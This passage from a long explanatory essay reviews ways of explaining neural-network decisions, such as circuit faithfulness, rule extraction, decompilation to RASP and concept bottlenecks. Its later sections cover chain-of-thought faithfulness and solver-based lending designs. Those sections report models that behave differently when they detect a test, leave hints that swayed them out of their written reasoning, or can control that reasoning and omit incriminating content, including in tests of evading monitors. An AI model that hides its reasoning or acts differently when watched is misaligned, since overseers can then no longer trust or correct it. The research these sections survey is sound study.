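| half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The third circuit has the best scores of the three, but most of its connections come from only one of the two separate circuits. A researcher who treated it as a single mechanism would therefore be describing something that doesn't exist.

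This can happen by accident within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote different versions of each task, for instance by asking about the first object in a list or the eighth, and found a circuit for each version. They tested pairs of these circuits and found that each circuit could replace the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. In one model, the circuit for the first object scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Rai and colleagues recommend sorting prompts by which connections matter for them before looking for circuits. A circuit for "refusing loans" may therefore not describe how the network reached a particular refusal.

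Faithfulness scores can rank the worse of two circuits higher. The usual score is based on how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four search methods on this score and on how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher score agreed with the model less often.

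Some disagreement is unsurprising, since a circuit can have slightly better probabilities and slightly worse answers. In a separate comparison of circuits that the researchers had deliberately altered, such reversals typically lowered agreement by only one to four percentage points when the replaced values came from other prompts. The results were much worse when values were replaced with zero. On a task about comparing years, the better-scoring circuit was then the wrong choice in 53% of pairs, by an average of about 26 points.

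Geng and colleagues attribute this to patching itself. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the circuit's inputs, so the score partly measures how well the circuit handles unusual inputs. To test this, they picked 100 cases where the problem persisted and restored some of the original signals. The better circuit then got the better score in 96 of them. This is good evidence for their explanation, though the cases were selected. Their measure of agreement is a better guide than the score, but it also involves running the circuit with replaced values, so it doesn't show how the undisturbed model works.

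### Circuits with guarantees

Most circuit tests use a sample of prompts and a few replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verification program to check every input in a given region, such as all slight variations of a picture. If the program proves that the network and its circuit never differ in output by more than a set amount when given the same input, the circuit is faithful throughout that region. A similar proof covers every replacement value that the rest of the network could produce from inputs in the region. Tiny changes to the input broke circuits that the researchers had found by sampling.

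In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead guarantee that the circuit doesn't depend on a few of the examples used to find it. They repeat the search many times, each time on a random part of the examples, and keep only the components that nearly every search selects. If each search leaves out 90% of the examples and a component must appear in more than 95% of the searches, their formula guarantees with high confidence that the component would stay in the circuit after any five additions, deletions or swaps of examples.

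In an image classifier's circuit for crocodiles, certification kept a neuron that responds to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. For language tasks, the certified circuits were up to 80% smaller, with the same or better accuracy. But a stable circuit can still be wrong. If every photograph of a crocodile also shows water, each search will probably select neurons that respond to water.

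The two guarantees also apply to models of different sizes. Hadad and colleagues worked with image classifiers that are commonly used to test verification software and are much smaller than modern language models. Anani and colleagues' method only needs repeated searches, so it can be used on any model on which the search can be run. The largest language model they used was GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters.

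Faster computers will be of limited help, because the strongest kinds of minimality are hard to establish in principle. Finding a circuit with at least one indispensable component takes about 15 tests for a network with 32,000 connections, since a program can keep halving the range it searches. Ensuring that every connection is indispensable can take up to about a billion tests. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2025 that finding a smallest possible circuit is intractable in the worst case for ordinary multilayer networks, and that many related problems stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough. As with the problems SAT solvers handle, real cases may be much easier than the worst case, but nobody has yet shown this for large language models.

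### Whole models or particular questions

Researchers disagree about what to aim for, given these results. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in 2025 for what Barez and colleagues call *ambitious* interpretability, which seeks a full account of how a model works. Its supporters argue that a partial account can't rule out a fault or a deceptive process in the unexplained part. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of a full account. The plan is to start with tests that today's circuits can pass and make the tests stricter as methods improve.

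Results from the past year are somewhat encouraging for this side. The in-context learning circuit is far more detailed than a sceptic might have expected in models of that size, and the experiments ran on one GPU. Three models from different developers used much the same algorithm, although the attention heads that carried it out differed. If large models share a modest number of such algorithms, explaining them might be less work than their billions of parameters suggest.

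Neel Nanda and colleagues, also in 2025, argued for a *pragmatic* approach. They think researchers can do a great deal of good without full understanding. In their view, researchers should choose tasks they can test on current models and use whatever method works, even if it doesn't examine the model's internals. Barez and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that was linked to its awareness of being tested. By suppressing it, they could see how the model behaved without that awareness, and they didn't need to know how the model recognised tests. In another study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and had several teams look for it with different methods, to compare the methods on a problem with a known answer.

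Barez and colleagues say that the right choice between the two depends on the purpose. They also estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and note that the rest of the model may handle unusual cases. When someone contests an automated decision, their case may well be unusual, so the circuit may not fully explain it.

The pragmatic approach seems stronger for tracing decisions when an investigator has a specific suspicion and the evidence confirms it. If patching a feature that represents an applicant's ethnicity changes a refusal into an approval, the investigator has found an influence that the lender must answer for, even if most of the model is not understood. A negative result is much weaker evidence. If the refusal stands, the model may ignore ethnicity, or a second component may carry the same information, as the backup heads did in GPT-2.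 Ruling out the second possibility requires a degree of completeness that the names circuit did not reach, and a lender implicitly claims that completeness when it calls its network completely transparent.

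## Turning a trained network into rules

A circuit explains one behaviour of a network. To explain all of its decisions, one could try to turn the whole network into rules. One way is to treat the network as a black box and build a rule set that gives the same answers. The other is to start from the weights and translate the network's computation into a readable program.

### Copying a network's answers

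Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree by questioning a network:

1. It replaces the real outcomes in the training data with the network's answers, because the tree has to copy the network's mistakes too.
2. It finds the endpoint of the tree with the most room for improvement, which it measures as the share of cases that reach the endpoint × (1 − fidelity there).
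3. It adds a test at that endpoint. If fewer than 1,000 training cases reach it, TREPAN invents more that satisfy the earlier tests and asks the network to classify them. A test can be a single condition or a count, such as "at least two of: low income, recent job, high debt".
4. It stops extending a branch once nearly all cases there get the same answer, and stops altogether at 15 tests.

*Fidelity* is the share of cases in which the rules give the same output as the network. Craven and Shavlik measured it on examples that they had kept out of training:

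| Task | Fidelity | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree learned from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| DNA that starts a gene | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| DNA that codes for protein | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The extracted trees had only 9 to 12 tests on average and were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. The networks were small, with at most 40 neurons in a single hidden layer.

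### What 95% agreement leaves out

A rule set with 95% fidelity reaches a different outcome from the network in one decision out of twenty. In those cases, an explanation based on the rules would describe a decision that the network didn't make. A lender can find these cases by running both systems, but it still has no explanation to give the applicants. In the other nineteen cases, the rules may reach the same outcome for different reasons, as in Rudin's example of an imitation that uses race where the original used age and criminal record.

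Fidelity is also an average, so common cases dominate it. If a lender's network refuses 5% of applicants, the single rule "grant every loan" has 95% fidelity but is wrong about every refusal, and refusals are the decisions people are most likely to question.

TREPAN's method of choosing where to add a test has the same bias. An endpoint that 40% of cases reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. One that 2% of cases reach, with 50% fidelity, scores only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. TREPAN improves the first endpoint before the second, although at the second the tree agrees with the network no more often than chance, and it may use up its 15 tests before it reaches the second.

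### Using the rules in place of the network

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) use a form of artificial evolution to produce rule sets that copy a network. Their program keeps a population of 100 rule sets and recombines and alters those that best match the network's answers, over 200 generations. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

They tested it on three medical datasets. Each network had two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, and learned only from typical patients, whose measurements all fell in the middle of the range. The researchers kept patients with extreme values for a separate test. These are the average results of the second version over ten runs, with the middle 80% of the data counted as typical:

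| Dataset | Typical patients: network | Typical patients: rules | Extreme patients: network | Extreme patients: rules | Conditions in the rule set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 92.5% | 1.5 |
| Heart disease | 88.8% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 84.8% | 7.0 |
| Diabetes | 74.9% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 5.8 |

The percentages are accuracies. Kodavanti and colleagues count conditions instead of rules, and without the preference for short rule sets the averages were 39, 132 and 103 conditions. They don't report fidelity on the test patients, but for breast cancer it can be worked out. The network was right about every typical patient, so the rules' fidelity equals their accuracy, 94.7%. For extreme patients, the rules were right 16.6 percentage points more often than the network, so they must have disagreed with it in at least 16.6% of cases, and their fidelity was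 at most 83.4%.

The conclusion by Kodavanti and colleagues that black-box systems "can, in fact, be made explainable" is doubtful for the breast cancer network. The rules did better than the network on extreme patients only because they gave different answers from it. A doctor who relied on the network and took the rules as its reasons would therefore be misled about at least one in six extreme patients.

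A hospital could avoid this by discarding the network and using the rules instead. Fidelity would no longer matter, because the rules themselves would make the decisions. Accuracy would not drop on the heart disease data. On the breast cancer data, it would fall by 5 points for typical patients and rise by 17 points for extreme ones.

But if the rules are going to replace the network, it may not be worth training one. An earlier program, EVOTER, evolves rules directly from patients' records. NeuroRule and EVOTER can be compared 18 times, once for each combination of the three datasets, three definitions of "typical" and two groups of patients. NeuroRule's rules were more accurate in 15 comparisons without the preference for short rule sets, but EVOTER's were more accurate in 10 with it. So copying a network had no clear advantage when the rules were short enough to read, which supports Rudin's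 advice to learn readable rules from the start.

The network is more useful when the original records are gone. Kodavanti and colleagues also generated random patients, classified them with the network and evolved rules from the results. The longer rule sets' accuracy on typical heart patients fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. The researchers think the network was unreliable in regions with little training data, and that the rules reproduced its mistakes there.

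### Reading a program from the weights

An imitation of a network can show what the network decides but not how. To find out how, researchers have translated transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, into RASP. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one approach, which restricts training to weights that can be converted into a valid program.

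In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first rewrite a transformer trained in the ordinary way as a program that computes the same thing. The translation is exact if a step that rescales the values in each layer can be replaced by multiplication by fixed numbers. The program has separate lines for the many routes that information can take through the network, so it is enormous. For a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent character in a text, it had 16,201,616 lines.

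The second step removes whatever hardly affects the answers and, where possible, replaces tables of learned numbers with simple operations such as "the same character". The resulting three lines count how often each character occurs and choose the most frequent.

Another network had learned to copy a string in which no character repeats. Its program does two things:

1. Beside each character in the original, it notes the character that came before.
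2. It finds the place where that note matches the character it has just written, and writes the character it finds there.

To copy "dog", it writes "d", finds the "o" with a "d" noted beside it, and writes "o".

Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the network on at least 90% of test inputs, so these programs can also be approximations. An input counts as a match only if the program's answers agree with the network's at every position, a stricter test than TREPAN's. The method worked on all eight simple algorithmic tasks where a network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, and failed on the three where none could. On tasks about strings that follow exact rules, such as properly nested brackets, it worked for 9 of the 14 where a network could handle longer inputs.

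Huang and colleagues suggest that no short program exists for the networks that couldn't handle longer inputs. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the method can miss a short program that does exist.

This approach can also reveal differences that imitating a network's answers would miss. Huang and colleagues extracted two quite different programs for copying strings in which no pair of characters repeats. One builds a large table of three-character combinations, and the other only looks back through the text. A tree trained only on the programs' answers could not tell them apart where those answers agreed.

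All of these networks were tiny, with at most four layers. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model is equivalent to a simple program, though parts of it might be. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules in such parts. They wrote rules for when each feature they studied in the attention heads of GPT-2 small becomes active. One kind of rule promotes "English" when a text mentions a Canadian city and later "speaks". Another makes an exception if the city is Montreal. A third depends on which of two patterns occurs more often.

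About 100 rules of the first kind described most features well, although the rules worked less well in later layers. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer also had exceptions. Such exceptions are easy to miss, because people usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it, and the texts about Montreal would not be among them. The test was fairly lenient, since Friedman and colleagues compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it, and left out everything in between.

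### Half a million rules for one sentence

Some networks can't be converted into a short set of if-then rules. Suppose a network receives 20 true-or-false inputs and outputs whether the number of true inputs is odd, a property called *parity*. A rule set could do the same with rules that each conclude "odd" and a default of "even" when no rule applies.

Each rule in this set must test all 20 inputs, because a rule that left one out would apply to two cases that differ only in that input, and one of them would be even. Each rule therefore covers a single case. Half of the 2²⁰ possible cases are odd, so the set needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rules with 20 conditions each. *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits* (Blais and Tan, 2013) credits this result to Lupanov, who also proved that no other true-or-false function needs more rules.

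A network can do it with 20 hidden neurons. The first outputs 1 if at least one input is true, the second if at least two are, and so on. The last neuron adds these outputs with alternating signs:

> h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + … − h₂₀

If three inputs are true, the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd. If four are true, it is 0, which means even. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that 20 hidden neurons are also enough with ReLU neurons, a common type without a hard threshold. However, training may not find such a network, and *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) examines why.

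Allowing some errors makes the rule set smaller, but not small enough to read. Blais and Tan's results imply that 95% agreement requires at least about 38,000 rules, and that 262,144 are enough.

Parity is an unrealistic lending policy, but it shows how strongly the length of an explanation depends on the language used. The network's whole policy fits in one English sentence, "Refuse anyone who has an odd number of problems." If rules could count inputs, ten would be enough: "exactly 1 is true", "exactly 3 are true", and so on up to 19.

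### What a shorter explanation must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states the trade-off between length and error without tying it to if-then rules. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function f. If f is the network and g is an explanation that imitates it:

> If K(g) < K(f), then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

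The proof is that if g matched f on every input, g's program would also compute f, so f's shortest program could not be longer than g's.

An explanation can still be smaller than the network, because the shortest program may be far smaller. This was probably true of the network that Huang and colleagues reduced from 16 million lines to three. There is no general way to calculate K(f), so a lender can't use the theorem to find out whether its own network has a short exact explanation. The theorem also guarantees only that there will be at least one error, which could be one case in a billion.

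To approximate any function whose output changes gradually, Rao divides the range of each input into small intervals and stores one output for each combination of intervals. Halving the error requires twice as many intervals per input, so with 20 inputs the number of combinations grows about a millionfold. A particular network may have a much shorter description, but this growth gives some idea of how much storage a method may need if it has to work for every network.

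A single decision is easier to explain than a whole system, because the explanation only has to hold for similar cases. Rao proves that, for a given length, the best local explanations are on average at least as accurate as the best explanation of the whole system. A sufficient reason, such as high debt in the loan example, can be both short and exactly true. Parity has no short sufficient reason, because changing any one input changes the answer, so a sufficient reason has to list the values of all 20 inputs.

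A better vocabulary can also help. Rao notes that switching programming languages changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may be decisive for a human reader. A person who already understands "odd" needs one sentence where another might need half a million rules.

### Networks that work through named concepts

Engineers can build concepts that people have chosen, such as "wheel" or "yellow", into a network. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates which of these concepts apply to the input, then computes its answer only from those estimates.

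Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, let an image classifier learn its own concepts instead. They insert a sparse autoencoder into the network, and the later layers receive only what it can rebuild from the active concepts. This leaves none of the error terms found in attribution graphs. The layers also have no added constants, so the score for each class is exactly a sum:

> score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + …

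Each concept's value is also a sum of contributions from the pixels. In one photograph, a concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, drops by less than 3%.

Without the yellow, the score might fall by more or less than 4.3%, because the weights in the sum depend on the picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore deleted concepts in order of their contributions. The score fell faster than when they used rankings from other methods, which is good evidence that the largest contributions matter most. They also found a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision. Deleting only a few of these in one layer sharply reduced accuracy, but because they are always active, they can hardly explain why the network classified a particular picture as a bus.

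The contributions in a FaCT trace are exact, but its concepts have no names until someone supplies them, and those names are guesses. In a study, 38 volunteers found the concepts much easier to interpret than the channels of a similar network without the autoencoder. The researchers also used a program to name six concepts that the network found in a basketball photograph it had mistaken for volleyball. For each concept, they chose the best of the program's three suggestions. The names included "balls" and "jerseys", but also "flexible" for a concept that the researchers describe as limbs.

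Even when the concepts are named in advance, their values can carry unintended information, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose a lender's network has to estimate "high debt" on a scale from 0 to 1 before it decides. Training rewards accurate decisions, so the network may learn to give indebted applicants 0.91 in one postcode and 0.94 in another, and the next layer may learn to treat the two values differently. An applicant reading the trace would see "high debt: 0.94" and not know that the postcode mattered. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that such a number can't be read as the probability that the concept is present. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate scores for unintended information about the final answer and about other concepts.

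*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every concept to yes or no. This would remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.94. The network could still mark some applicants as heavily indebted because of their postcode, but the lender could catch this by comparing the network's answer with the debt on file. To check a concept such as "wheel", a person would have to look at the pictures.

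*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that people can rarely list every concept a task requires, so some leakage is often necessary for the network to be accurate and respond sensibly when a person corrects one of its concepts. This is a reasonable argument for allowing leakage in a classifier. However, even benign leakage influences decisions without appearing among the named concepts, so a lender that allows it can't claim that its traces have full coverage.

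## Reasons written by language models, and models that hand decisions to a solver

Language models can explain their decisions in ordinary sentences, without unnamed concepts or half a million rules. Suppose a lender gives a language model its two refusal rules and an application. The model writes that an income of 21,000 is low, that a job begun five months ago is recent, and that the lender should refuse. This *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, looks like a rule engine's log.

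A rule engine can't fire Rule 1 until it has stored "income is low" as a fact. When a language model writes the same words, they become part of its input, so its decision may depend on them. But the model also draws on the original application for every word it writes, so any detail in the application can affect the decision directly. An applicant's postcode could make the model more likely to refuse without appearing in the written reasoning.

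Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which the text can misrepresent the computation, and note that no single test detects them all:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The text justifies an answer that was already settled | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions it |
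| Writing gives the model more room to compute, but the words don't describe what it computes | Alter or remove the text, and see whether the answers get worse |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether the answers get worse |

An attribution graph can check the text against the model's internal steps more directly, but most such graphs are still too hard to interpret.

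### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their reasoning.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. In another experiment, training made models exploit hints more often, but their reasoning still mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

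Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint given in words changed the answer to the one it suggested. Young then measured in two ways whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One used a single language model as judge, and the other searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three judges. These are the results for five of the models, with a rougher keyword count for the final answer:

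| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (single judge) | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (phrases and panel) | Final answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice what Anthropic's researchers reported, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate also depends heavily on the judging method. When hints were attributed to a Stanford professor, the single judge found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases and the other method in 97.3%. The single judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the other method required only a matching phrase. A model's disclosure rate therefore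 means little unless the hints and the judging method are reported with it.

The last column matters most to an applicant because these models write a draft, which users often can't see, before writing a separate answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The hint was mentioned only in the draft in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither the draft nor the answer in 11.8%. A refusal letter written by such a model could therefore omit a factor discussed in its draft.

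Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because many influences act on a model's answer at once and a short text has to leave some out. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. For instance, a professor's supposed opinion might lead the model to write a one-sided argument, which then leads it to the professor's answer.

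A test to separate the two explanations had three small models write many versions of their reasoning. If a hint was missing only because the written reasoning was selective, it should appear in some versions. For the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 versions mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For hints in data tags or visual markers, writing more versions made little difference.

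Some of the apparent unfaithfulness is therefore probably incompleteness. Incompleteness is still a problem for an applicant, though, because she receives one explanation, not 16, and it may omit the influence she would want to contest.

### Tasks too hard to do without writing

Written reasoning is more trustworthy on hard tasks. A standard language model passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word, in one direction. To use a result from the last layer in further computation, it has to output text and take that text back as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the text at some point. In the same way, most people can add two small numbers in their heads but need paper for long division.

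In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B reveals an answer as fast as it forms inside the model. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal values partway through the reasoning. Another language model read the same unfinished text and judged whether it had reached an answer. The researchers then compared how quickly the probe and the second model became accurate as the text went on. A difference near 0 between these rates means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as it formed inside the model.

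| Model | Easier questions, mostly recall | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easier questions, the probe could often find the answer almost from the start, while the models continued to write out their reasoning. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy. On the harder questions it cut only 30%, which suggests that more of the text there contributed to the answer. GPT-OSS-120B still showed a sizeable gap on those questions, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that the text reflects the computation as it happens.

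In 2026, Dhoot gave 11 models two kinds of hint. Simple hints stated an answer, while coded hints had to be worked out. For example, one coded hint numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is the 24th letter, so it counts as 23, and D counts as 3. Their sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C. The models silently followed simple hints 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same answers without a hint, with the largest increase for GPT-5.5. For coded hints, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that used them generally wrote out the calculation. Dhoot notes that the models may have been unable to decode these hints silently, or just less inclined to follow them.

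Models are quickly becoming able to do harder tasks without written reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete without written reasoning at a 50% success rate. That length has doubled roughly every year for six years and passed three minutes with GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough figure of 15 to 40 minutes. Davies and Bearman add that, according to press reports, Astra's design lets it do more reasoning without text, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

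OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

These figures come from mathematics, coding and similar puzzles, but they are discouraging for anyone who wants to trace a loan decision. The lender's policy requires three comparisons and one division, which a person can do in under a minute. Current models can probably do that without writing out any steps, so the text they write is least likely to reflect the computation when the decision is a routine refusal.

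### Predicting other decisions from a written reason

Written reasons may still be informative about such decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models decide, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave, and explain each decision. Five other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case that differed in one or two facts. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. If a is the share of correct predictions:

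> gain = (a with explanation − a without) / (1 − a without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, it provides 20% of the possible improvement. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had made the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger, so the explanations seem to contain some information that an outsider could not have guessed. But an applicant with a copy of the lender's two rules could in principle predict every decision, a gain of 100%.

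Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the similar case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. In a version with the sexes swapped, it steered the car into the men. A reader of the first explanation would not have learned that sex mattered. This example is not typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race.

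### Real quotations and justified judgements

A lender could require the model to quote evidence for each of its reasons, and a program could check the quotations. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026), a study of automated job interviews, measured how much this helps. A language model assessed 216 invented interview answers on three criteria each. For each criterion, it had to classify the evidence as positive, negative or insufficient, and support a positive or negative finding with a quotation. A program then checked that the quoted words appeared in the answer.

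Fixed rules turned the results into a recommendation. The system rejected the candidate if any criterion had verified negative evidence, advanced the candidate to the next stage if all three had verified positive evidence, and deferred the decision otherwise.

The check flagged only 6 of the 648 assessments. Without it, 9 of the system's 200 recommendations to advance or turn down a candidate disagreed with a reference judgement. With it, the system deferred five more answers, and 8 of the remaining 195 recommendations disagreed. In an earlier round, there were 26 disagreements with or without the check. The reference judgements came mostly from the same family of AI models that had written the answers, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Even so, the check seems to have had little to find, because the model rarely invented a quotation.

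Alsayed distinguishes between a quotation that someone can trace and a judgement that the quotation justifies. Suppose a candidate says "I told the customer I would look into it", and the model records this as positive evidence of problem-solving. The words are in the transcript, but they show only that the candidate made a promise. A string search can't detect that the quotation fails to support the judgement, and a reader may be less likely to question the judgement when a real quotation appears beside it.

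### Letting a rule engine decide

Alsayed's system is a mixed design, in which a language model turns text into facts or constraints and a rule engine or solver makes the final decision. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method in which the model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it. The answer then follows from the written steps, but the method works only for questions that can be expressed as a program. Porcelli (2026), in *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, describes combining language models with DMN, a notation for business decisions, so that business leaders can own the rules while engineers maintain the surrounding software.

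Suppose a new customer writes to the lender in August: "I take home 1,750 a month from the bakery. I've had a permanent job there since March, after two years of weekend shifts, and I owe 9,000 on my car."

| Step | Result | Done by | Exact trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the letter | income 21,000; job 5 months; debt 9,000 | language model | no |
| Apply the limits | 21,000 is below 24,000, so income is low; 5 months is under a year, so the job is recent; 9,000 is less than half of 21,000, so debt is acceptable | rule engine | yes |
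| Apply Rule 1 | low income and recent job, so refuse | rule engine | yes |
| Write to the applicant | a letter that gives the reasons | language model | no |

The exact trace starts with the three recorded facts and ends with the refusal. The lender can replay every step in it and calculate a minimal sufficient reason, which here is low income combined with a recent job.

The facts taken from the letter may well have settled the decision before the trace starts. The applicant gave her take-home pay, and if the lender's limit applies to income before tax, her income could be above 24,000. She has also worked at the bakery for 29 months if the weekend shifts count. Either correction alone would get her the loan. The uncorrected figures would still pass a quotation check, because "1,750 a month" and "since March" are in the letter.

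The last step has the same weakness as any other written reason. A language model could write a fluent letter that gives the car debt as the reason for the refusal, even though the debt played no part in it. The lender can avoid this by filling in fixed sentences from the trace, much as MYCIN did in the 1970s.

### How often the reading goes wrong

Alsayed's results give some idea of how unreliable the reading step can be. The system disagreed with the references in 13.5% of recommendations in the earlier round and 4% in the final one. Because the rules were fixed, the most likely cause is a difference in how the answers were read.

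Each interview answer also came in three wordings meant to have the same content. In five sets of three, the system advanced two of the wordings and deferred the other. In a preliminary experiment, an earlier version advanced one wording of an answer about duplicate orders and rejected the other two. Some of these wordings may have differed in substance, but a rule engine's trace would contain no errors for any of them.

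A cautious lender could have the model read each letter several times and act only if the readings agree. Alsayed tried something similar by deferring every set of equivalent wordings that produced different recommendations. In the earlier round, this held back 26 more recommendations, 11 of which had disagreed with the references. In the final round, it held back 11, only one of which had disagreed. Repetition also can't catch a mistake the model makes every time, such as treating take-home pay as income before tax.

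Small error rates add up across a case. If a decision needs ten facts and a model reads each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all ten right in only about 90% of cases. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for the facts, 90% for whole cases or 100% for the solver's inferences, so a buyer needs to know which of these a figure measures.

### What the solver catches and what it certifies

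A solver can catch a translation error only if the error breaks one of the constraints or leaves out something required:

| Error by the language model | What happens |
|---|---|
| It records a job that starts next year | The solver reports a conflict, provided that someone has written a constraint against future dates |
| It leaves out the debt | The program stops if debt is a required fact, but may otherwise treat the applicant as having none |
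| It records take-home pay as income before tax | The solver accepts the figure and decides from it |
| It translates "low income *and* a recent job" as "low income *or* a recent job" | The solver accepts the rule and refuses people whom the policy would approve |

In the last two cases, a proof log would pass every check, because the refusal follows from the facts and rules in the file.

The "or" error is more serious than the income error because it affects every applicant, but it is also easier to prevent. If the model translates the policy only once, a lawyer can compare a few dozen rules with the original before anyone uses them. Nobody could finish that review in time if the model translated the policy again for every application.

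The facts are new in each case, so someone has to check them every time, and the applicant is well placed to do it. If the lender shows her "income before tax: 21,000" and "time in job: 5 months" before the engine decides, she can correct or dispute either one. She would have no such list to correct if a network decided directly from her letter.

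## What the law asks an explanation of a decision to contain

A loan applicant can correct a wrong income figure only if the lender shows it to her. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them, and a separate right to learn the logic behind an automated decision. Other laws require companies to keep records that an applicant may never see. A lender can meet one of these duties and fail another, because a record that lets an inspector reconstruct a decision may not give the applicant a reason she can understand and dispute.

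### Logs and explanations in the AI Act

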